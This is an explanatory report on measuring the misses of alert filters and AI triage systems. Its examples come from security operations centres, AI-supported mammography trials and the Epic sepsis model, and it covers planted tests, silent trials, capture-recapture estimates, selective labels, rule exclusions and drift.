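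When reviewers find a real alert in the sample, they should therefore look for others from the same event. If the filter escalated any of them, the event does not count as missed, although the delay may still matter. If it dismissed them all, the event had several chances of entering the sample, and the team should divide the alert's weight by the number of alerts the event raised. Suppose the four real alerts found in the higher-scored group turn out as follows:

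| Alerts found | What reviewers learn about the event | Contribution to missed alerts | Contribution to missed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both belong to one attack whose ten alerts were all dismissed | 20 | 2 × (10 ÷ 10) = 2 |
| 1 | The filter escalated another alert from the same attack | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | The attack raised no other alert | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 40 | 12 |

The estimate falls from 40 missed alerts to 12 missed events. The team would have to group the 200 escalated alerts in the same way to calculate the share of events kept, which could be higher or lower than the share of alerts kept. Neither figure would include events that raised no alert. The court's procedure has a similar limit, because it assumes that earlier keyword searches did not leave out relevant documents. If the searches found 80% of the relevant documents and the review kept 80% of those, overall recall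 would be 64%.

A team should also consider how serious the missed events are. It can multiply each event's weight by an estimate of the harm the event could cause, then add up the results. But with so few missed events found, a single serious one could dominate the total, and a sample that happened to contain no serious events would make the filter look safe.

Sampling the most serious types of alert separately is more reliable. Suppose that 1,000 of the 95,000 lower-scored alerts report that someone may have gained administrator rights. A random sample of 500 from the whole group would include only about five of them, and even if all five were harmless, as many as 450 of the 1,000 could be real. Reviewing all 1,000 would take about 17 hours at one minute each, and the only uncertainty left would be whether the reviewers judged them correctly.

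## Finding missed events with planted tests, parallel running and outside records

Reviewing dismissed alerts cannot reveal events that never triggered an alert. Four of the successful attacks on the Illinois supercomputing centre triggered none. To find or count such events, a team needs information that does not come from the detector. It can stage events itself, have people keep checking everything while the filter runs in parallel, look for later records of harm, or compare what two separate detectors caught.

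### Planted tests

Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. Security teams similarly authorise testers to attack the company's own network. The testers know how many events they planted, so the share that reaches a person is a direct estimate of the hit rate.

If a filter passes on 97 of 100 planted events, the 95% interval for the share it keeps is about 91% to 99%. To be confident that it misses fewer than 2%, a team needs about 150 planted events with no misses. An audit of dismissed alerts needed a sample of 46,000 with no missed events to support the same claim. The planted test needs far fewer cases because every case is an event the filter should pass on, but its result applies only to events that resemble the planted ones.

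Suppose 80 of the 100 planted attacks use familiar methods and 20 use new ones, and the filter keeps all 80 of the familiar attacks but only 17 of the new ones. If half of real attacks use new methods, the filter would keep about 92.5% of real attacks, not the 97% it kept in the test. The share of new-method attacks it keeps could also be as low as 62%, because the test included only 20 of them. The true figure may be lower still, because testers can't plant attacks that nobody has thought of.

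Where testers insert the event also determines which parts of the system they test. A fake alert in the queue tests the filter and the analyst, while a staged break-in also tests the detector. Hospitals cannot induce cardiac arrest in a patient to test a monitor, so engineers feed it a recorded or simulated signal, which may be cleaner than the signal from a restless patient.

Filters and people may also respond differently to a test than to a real event. A filter trained on past decisions could learn to dismiss anything from the addresses of companies that regularly test the network, and would then miss their planted events even if it could catch a real intruder. Analysts who know an exercise is under way may look harder than usual, so the test may overstate how many real events they catch. Frequent planted events can also help people notice real ones by making targets less rare. This is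 good for safety, but the measured hit rate will then be too high for staff who work without such tests.

### Replays and silent trials

Running a filter in parallel with people tests it on real events. In a replay, developers run it on stored cases with known outcomes. In a silent trial, the filter processes new cases as they arrive and records its decisions without acting on them, so staff still see everything. In a randomised deployment, staff use the filter on randomly chosen cases and handle the rest without it.

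*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a replay and then a silent trial of Google's system for reading mammograms. The replay used 115,973 scans from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where two people read each scan. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and increased the number of cancers found by about 18%. The person and the AI together found 231 cancers that two people had missed, but they also missed 40 that two people had found, 35 of which were high-risk. A replay can show which events a new system would miss, even when it finds more overall.

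The scans in the replay dated from 2015 and 2016. In 2023 the team ran the AI silently at 12 sites in London, with a threshold based on the old data. In about the first two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. A stricter threshold lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. The area under its ROC curve was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so it still separated cancers from healthy scans well, but the threshold was wrong for the new scans. Because the AI was running silently, the team found the problem before it caused any unnecessary recalls.

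Neither method can show how people will behave once they use the filter. A radiologist who knows that a machine will also read the scan may look less carefully or examine only the areas it marks. The simulation of the NHS scans combined the AI's decisions with those of readers who had never worked with it. Researchers can measure such changes in behaviour only in a deployment, and without randomisation it is hard to separate them from other changes that happen at the same time.

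RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that reading workload fell by 33.5% after the Copenhagen region began having only one radiologist read the scans that AI rated likely normal. The share of women with a detected cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and false positives fell. But the two groups of women attended in different years, so differences in the women, staff or equipment could explain part of the improvement. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the more precise gains in this field come from studies without randomisation, which is the pattern such differences would produce.

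### Cancers found between screening rounds

Some misses are discovered later by someone outside the system. Target, for example, learned of its data theft from the Justice Department. In breast screening, the usual evidence of a miss is an interval cancer, which is diagnosed between a clear scan and the next scheduled one. *Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography*, the Danish study, guaranteed only 180 days of follow-up in a programme that screens women every two years, so it could not count most of these cancers.

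The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported breast cancer screening or to standard reading by two radiologists, and followed them for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In the AI-supported group, the AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read a scan, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. This reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

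| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (calculated from the sensitivity) | About 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial did not establish that AI reduces missed cancers, although Lund University claimed "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result met their standard for being no worse. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging, but the counts were small.

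Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose by a statistically significant amount. This was mainly because screening found about 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next round would have found, or that would never have made the woman ill. The rise is therefore weaker evidence that AI prevented harmful misses than it first appears.

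Many interval cancers were invisible or had not yet developed at the time of the scan, so they do not count as misses. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 women with interval cancers, and the radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% of cases. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* puts the share missed at 12.9% in one British group and about 20% in the national programme.

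New cancers should be about equally common in both arms of a randomised trial, so they do not bias the comparison, but they make an increase in misses harder to detect. If a fifth of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group were visible on the earlier scan, about 19 were misses. Another 19 would double the misses but raise the interval cancer rate by only 20%, which is the limit the researchers had set. MASAI's best estimate is that interval cancers fell, but its confidence interval does not rule out a near doubling of misses.

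The length of follow-up can change a miss rate more than the choice of filter does. In the NHS replay, Kelly and colleagues had records for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round three years later. The table shows the AI's sensitivity for increasing lengths of follow-up, calculated from their figures.

| Cancers counted | Total | Flagged by the AI | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
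| Found at the original screening | 876 | About 800 | 91% |
| Also those found before the next round | 1,212 | About 884 | 73% |
| Also those found at the next round | 2,001 | About 1,082 | 54% |

The AI made the same decisions in every row. The 91% is too favourable because it leaves out every cancer the human readers missed, and the 54% is too harsh because it includes cancers nobody could have seen on the original scan. On the longest follow-up, the AI's sensitivity was higher than the first human reader's, which was 44%.

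### Scans that no radiologist reads

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial cannot show that it is safe to let AI remove scans from human reading. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian replay of 30,724 examinations that considered this design. Sending only the high-risk scans to a radiologist could have reduced human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That figure excludes any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

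A Spanish team tested the idea on 31,301 women as they attended screening. According to Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, scans the AI rated low-risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Compared with ordinary double reading, the radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower. They detected 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, and the recall rate was 5.5% instead of 4.8%. Across the whole group, that is roughly 31 more cancers found and 220 more women recalled.

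These results are promising, but the increase in detection combines two effects. AI support can help radiologists find more cancers in the scans they read, but removing low-risk scans can only cause cancers to be missed. A clinic could avoid those misses by giving radiologists AI support on every scan, though this would save much less work. Ordinary double reading also continued during the study, so radiologists could still catch a cancer in a scan that the AI had ruled out. Women would not have that protection in routine use. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that the evidence up to 2025 supports AI for triage and as a second reader, but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

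AI can also search for misses among the cases that people have dismissed. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a 2026 report on the GEMINI study, human readers assessed every scan without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against a recall but the AI had flagged the scan for one, two or three senior readers looked at it again. This adds work, but it can find missed cancers at once instead of months later.

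### The Epic sepsis model

Hospital records can also be a misleading standard. Epic Systems makes patient-record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A team led by Andrew Wong compared the scores with later records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 the company had claimed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients and 12% of its alerts were correct.

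Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic relied on billing codes, which he considered an imprecise record of the illness and its timing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later supported the lower figure, with a combined area of 0.65 across 922,754 cases.

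Those results describe the first version. Epic released a second in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version raised the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

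The new version is clearly better, but at those thresholds it still misses 40% of the cases studied. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using such early scores. In Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching 42% of all cases, although staff may already have recognised many of the excluded ones. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 between health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

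A live alert can also change the record that researchers use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing. If an alert prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, a prediction that might otherwise have counted as a false alarm may count as correct.

A silent trial avoids this problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, stored the second version's scores for 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing them to staff. They then applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits, which gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, and areas of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. A hospital could therefore appear to have a better or worse model by choosing another definition.

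Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model was only detecting sepsis that doctors already suspected. When they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test used when sepsis is suspected, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under the first definition. The area did not fall when they used only scores from before an order for blood cultures or antibiotics. The model may give less early warning than its headline accuracy suggests, but the evidence is mixed.

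Outside evaluations can lag years behind the software. Wong and colleagues knew of no earlier external evaluation across several health systems of the second version, although 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version then, four years after the critical results from Michigan.

### Estimating what two detectors both missed

Two detectors that watch the same events can provide an estimate of how many neither of them found. Suppose one finds 60 real events, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second detector found 40 of the first one's 60 events, so its hit rate appears to be two-thirds. If its 50 events are two-thirds of the total, there were 75:

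estimated total = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both

Together, the two detectors found 70 different events and missed an estimated five. With chance variation alone, the number missed by both could be anywhere from zero to about 11.

The formula assumes that finding an event with one detector does not make the other more or less likely to find it. If both detectors tend to miss the same events, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 events, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each detector independently finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 50 events, with 41 in common. Together they find 59 and miss 41, but the formula estimates a total of 61, which implies that they missed only two.

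The NHS replay allows a rough check of the formula on real data. Human readers found 876 cancers at screening and the AI flagged about 1,082, with about 800 on both lists. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 1,185 cancers, with about 27 on neither list. Follow-up revealed 2,001 cancers, so about 843 were on neither list. Most of those may have been impossible to see on the original scans, but if even one in ten was visible, the formula's estimate accounts for less than a third of the visible cancers that both the readers and the AI missed.

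In breast screening, AI and human readers are likely to miss some of the same cancers. The AI flagged 91% of the cancers that human readers had found but only 25% of the interval cancers, which they had not found. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports a similar pattern in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The tool had marked the correct place in only three of 18 cancers diagnosed after a clear scan.

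The estimate can also be too high. If a security tool blocks an attack immediately, a second tool further inside the network cannot detect it, so fewer events appear on both lists. Poor record-keeping has the same effect. If staff failed to match ten of the 40 shared events because the two systems recorded different times or names, the estimated total would rise from 75 to 100. The method works best when the sources are very different, such as network alerts and reports from account holders, and staff match the records carefully.

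### Choosing between the methods

The choice of method depends partly on how many real events occur. The Swedish trial had 175 interval cancers and still left considerable uncertainty. The Illinois centre had 11 successful attacks in about four years, so randomising its alerts would reveal almost nothing about missed attacks. It would learn more from planting attacks and investigating how outsiders discovered the real ones. A hospital with thousands of sepsis cases can start with a replay, then run a silent trial and then randomise.

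| Method | Cost | Delay | Events covered | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted tests | Low for inserted alerts, higher for staged attacks | Hours to weeks | Only the kinds that someone thought to plant | Tests may be easier than real events, or recognisable as tests |
| Replay of past data | Low if the data and outcomes are on file | Days to weeks | Past events that someone recorded | Conditions may have changed, and unrecorded misses stay hidden |
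| Silent trial | Moderate, because staff still do all the work | Weeks to months, plus any follow-up | Current events that staff or later records identify | Staff behave as if the filter did not exist |
| Randomised deployment | High | Months to years | Events that come to light in either group | Few events, so a real increase in misses can look like chance |
| Outside records | Low if the records exist | Months to years | Events that surface later, even if no alert sounded | Some events never surface, and others began after the check |
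| Overlap between two detectors | Low if both already run | Days to weeks | An estimated number of events that neither found | Shared blind spots make the estimate too low |

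## Why filtering errors persist

When a filter escalates a harmless alert, an analyst opens it, sees the mistake and can correct the filter. But nobody opens a real alert that the filter dismisses, so the mistake goes unnoticed. The alert may then be labeled "benign" in the records only because the filter closed the case. If the team trains its next filter on those records, the new filter will learn to dismiss similar alerts.

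Bad luck is enough to start this loop. Suppose 5% of each detection rule's alerts are real. A team reviews 20 alerts from each rule, then lets the filter dismiss all alerts from any rule where fewer than 2% were real. For 36% of the rules, the 20 alerts will include no real ones, and the filter will dismiss everything those rules report from then on. Another rule's first 20 alerts might include three real ones, giving an estimate of 15%. Analysts will keep reading that rule's alerts, and the estimate will fall towards 5%. So further reviews correct the overestimates but never the underestimates.

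### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

A security team learns the truth only about the alerts its filter escalated. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where the court never learns whether a defendant would have failed to return if the judge doesn't release them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease from ECGs, links the problem to verification bias, which makes a filter's measured accuracy misleading. Selective labels can also distort the training of the next filter.

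Email filters have the same problem, because someone who never opens the spam folder cannot correct the filter when it puts a good message there. According to *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007), this missing feedback can severely impair some standard learning methods that adjust after each mistake.

Statistical corrections often fail too. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the usual adjustments for a biased sample may not work even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. For example, if a filter dismissed every alert of a certain kind, there are no known outcomes for that kind of alert to weight more heavily. De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest using decisions on which experts are consistent. This could fill some gaps, but it would also preserve any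 mistake the experts share, as happens with filters trained on doctors' overrides.

Overall accuracy can improve while such a bias grows. In an image experiment in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), a training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures over 90 rounds, with the model labelling either 50% or 80% of the added pictures. Its bias towards the label "dog" increased in both cases, and faster when it supplied more of the labels. Average accuracy still rose, by 2.4% in the 50% case and 1.6% in the 80% case, because the training set was larger. An alert filter could similarly become better at recognising common harmless alerts while learning to dismiss a rare kind of attack.

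Successful alerts can also bias the data used to train a filter's replacement. Suppose an alert leads to early treatment for a patient at high risk of sepsis, who then never develops it. A new model trained on that record may rate similar patients as low risk. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show that performance can worsen after such updates even if the fitting method improves.

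### Nine years of exclusions in SigmaHQ

People who write filtering rules by hand also leave old decisions in place. SigmaHQ is a public collection of security detection rules that has contributors from many organisations and records every change. An exclusion stops a rule from raising an alert in a particular circumstance, such as a routine software update. *The Exclusion Ratchet*, published in August 2026, analysed 8,234 revisions to the rules' detection logic over nine years. Contributors added exclusions in 1,642 of these revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider.

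The net number of exclusions per rule also rose, from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the collection's growth over this period does not explain the result. Contributors added more than half of the exclusions to rules that were over a year old.

To estimate how long exclusions last, the study used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival. An exclusion added last month and still in force has lasted at least a month, but nobody knows how much longer it will last. The method counts each exclusion for as long as it was observed:

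share still in force = product, over each time at which removals occur, of (1 − number removed ÷ number still under observation)

Suppose contributors remove 10 of 100 exclusions in the first year. Of the other 90, 40 are too recent to follow for a second year, and contributors remove five of the remaining 50 during that year. The estimated share still in place after two years is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Counting 15 removals out of 100 would give 85%, which is too high because it treats the 40 recent exclusions as if they had lasted two years.

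| Time since the exclusion was added | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|
| One month | 96.6% |
| Six months | 93.3% |
| One year | 89.9% |
| Three years | 86.7% |

An earlier analysis of the same rules, *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026), gave a very different impression. It found that about a third of rules alternated between widening coverage and reducing false positives, and that when contributors reversed a change, they typically did so within five days. But the five-day figure leaves out changes that nobody reversed, which include most exclusions.

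The 86.7% is approximate because the software recorded a removal when the number of exclusions in a rule fell back to its earlier level, without checking which one had gone. This method can hide removals, although *The Exclusion Ratchet* states that it can only overstate them. If a contributor adds a second exclusion and later withdraws the first, the count stays above its original level and the first still appears to be in force. As a rough check, even if each of the 304 withdrawals had ended a different exclusion, about 81% would have remained at the end of the study, so the main finding holds.

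Software also decided which revisions had added exclusions, and only the study's first author checked its decisions. This rater judged 120 revisions from the changes alone and could not decide on 27. Of the 58 decided cases that the software had called additions, the rater agreed with 48, or 83%. At that rate, about 1,360 of the 1,642 additions were genuine. There was no second rater, so how often another expert would have disagreed is unknown. The contributors' notes offer some independent support, since contributors mentioned false positives or similar reasons in 31% of the additions that could be matched to a note, but in only 3% of revisions that neither added nor withdrew exclusions.

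Exclusions lasted about as long whether a rule was the only one covering an attack technique or had a backup (p = 0.49). This is not strong evidence that the groups are the same, because only 71 exclusions were on rules without a backup. Contributors had removed eight of these (11%), compared with 14% of the others, but the true share for rules without a backup could be anywhere from about 6% to 21%.

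Exclusions likely persist in part because analysts usually review a rule after it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alert that might have led someone to reconsider the exclusion. This explanation fits the timing, since 76% of the removals happened within a year and very few after two, but the study did not test it.

A working security centre may behave differently from SigmaHQ. SigmaHQ's maintainers receive reports from many organisations and cannot easily tell when the last one has stopped using a program. A company's own team can remove an exclusion when it uninstalls the program, but it may also be busier and have less outside scrutiny. *Ruling the Rules*, which studied network detection rules in operational use, found that teams never modified most rules and deleted few, apart from occasional purges. This suggests neglect is common in working centres too, although the study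 covered whole rules rather than exclusions. SigmaHQ's exclusions also affect other organisations, which inherit them when they copy its rules.

### When alerts change

A filter can also get worse without anyone changing it, because its input changes. This is called drift. For example, a hospital may buy new monitors or admit sicker patients, or a company may install software that produces unfamiliar logs. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) distinguishes natural drift, in which ordinary users change their behaviour, from adversarial drift, in which fraudsters adapt to the detection system's decisions. Adversarial drift is especially dangerous for a filter because attackers have a reason to repeat whatever it filters out.

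Developers often test a filter by randomly dividing past alerts into a training set and a test set, which can hide drift. Suppose a hospital has two years of alarms and replaced all its monitors after the first year. Its filter misses 5% of real alarms from the kinds of monitor it was trained on and 30% from unfamiliar kinds. After a random split, the training set includes both kinds of monitor, so the test gives a miss rate of 5%. If the hospital trains the filter on the first year and tests it on the second, the miss rate is 30%. The 5% is a fair estimate while the hospital keeps its current monitors, but it doesn't show how the miss rate might change when they are next replaced.

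Random splits can also put alerts from the same event in both the training and test sets. A random fifth of the later Illinois data, for example, would contain about 223 real alerts, 220 of them from the single large attack. The filter would have trained on that attack's other 881 alerts, so the test would mostly measure whether it could recognise more alerts from the same attack.

Many teams can easily track the share of alerts a filter dismisses, but this dismissal rate is a poor warning of drift:

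dismissal rate = base rate × filter miss rate + (1 − base rate) × share of harmless alerts dismissed

The base rate is the share of incoming alerts that are real. When it is tiny, the miss rate has almost no effect on the total. The table shows a filter that receives 100,000 alerts a month.

| | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts received | 100 | 100 |
| Real alerts dismissed | 5 | 60 |
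| Harmless alerts dismissed, of 99,900 | 97,995 | 97,995 |
| Dismissal rate | 98.00% | 98.06% |
| Filter miss rate | 5% | 60% |

The filter misses 12 times as many real alerts, but its dismissal rate rises by only 0.06 percentage points. Analysts would see real alerts in their queue fall from 95 to 40, but fewer attacks that month could also explain the drop.

### Safeguards and their cost

Several safeguards can interrupt this loop. The table estimates how much time they would take for a team whose filter dismisses about 100,000 alerts a month. The team has 500 exclusions and adds 20 more each month. The minutes per task are assumptions.

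| Safeguard | Work each month | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions expire after a year | Reconsider 42 exclusions, ten minutes each | 7 hours |
| Every exclusion has a recorded reason and owner | Document 20 exclusions, two minutes each | 40 minutes |
| Reviewers see a random 1% of would-be dismissals | Judge 1,000 alerts, one minute each | 17 hours |
| Developers test the filter in time order | Reuse alerts that reviewers have already judged | None, but some engineering time |
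| The filter cannot dismiss the most serious types | Judge 1,000 more alerts, one minute each | 17 hours |

All five would take about 41 hours a month, or 2.5% of the time needed to read every dismissed alert.

An exclusion with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it. If it lapses, its alerts return and analysts can check whether they are still harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* recommends expiry or review dates but did not test them. Its results suggest that a year is a sensible limit, since contributors rarely removed exclusions older than that. An expiry date might have led the FAA to reconsider the "temporary" suppression at Guam before the crash there. Staff could still renew exclusions out of habit, so someone should check the evidence before each renewal. A team short of time should start with the exclusions that are broadest and easiest for attackers to exploit.

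A recorded reason helps the person who has to make that decision. *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites interviews with 17 security professionals, which indicated that rule tuning was largely undocumented. Industrial plants already keep such records when they approve alarm changes. But a record is not enough by itself. One SigmaHQ exclusion has a note saying that users should replace it with a narrower one suited to their own software, and the original had not changed for three and a half years. The owner should be a role rather than a named person, so that someone is still responsible when a person leaves.

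Random review is the only one of these safeguards that regularly supplies outcomes for all kinds of dismissed alert. The best evidence for it comes from simulations of insurance fraud in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025), which compared two ways of choosing claims to investigate. Always choosing the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud could leave the model with wrong estimates indefinitely. Choosing at random, with a higher chance of selection for claims predicted more likely to be fraudulent, appeared to correct the estimates over time. Fraud in the simulations followed a known formula, so the results support the principle but cannot show how well random review would work in a hospital or security centre.

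Reviewing a 1% sample reveals errors slowly. After the drift in the table, reviewers would have an 84% chance of finding at least one missed alert within three months, compared with 14% before the drift. Random review also cannot cover exclusions written into the detection rule, because the rule never creates alerts for the excluded events. To check these events, the team could run the rule without its exclusions on stored logs, or move the exclusions into the filter, so that the rule raises the alerts and the filter dismisses them.

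Testing in time order also needs those reviews, since a test that uses only escalated alerts would leave out the filter's misses. Ndichu and colleagues recommend such tests, give a 70/30 split as an example, and ask developers to report how performance declines over time. Developers should also keep all alerts from one attack or patient in the same set.

The time needed to protect serious alerts depends on how many types the team includes. In the five San Francisco intensive care units, asystole and ventricular fibrillation produced 950 alarms in a month, or about six per unit per day. Checking all of them at one minute each would take 16 hours. Adding ventricular tachycardia would take another 64 hours, mostly spent on false alarms. A short list takes little time to check, but it does not protect against a serious event that first appears as a minor alert, so random review should include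 the minor types.
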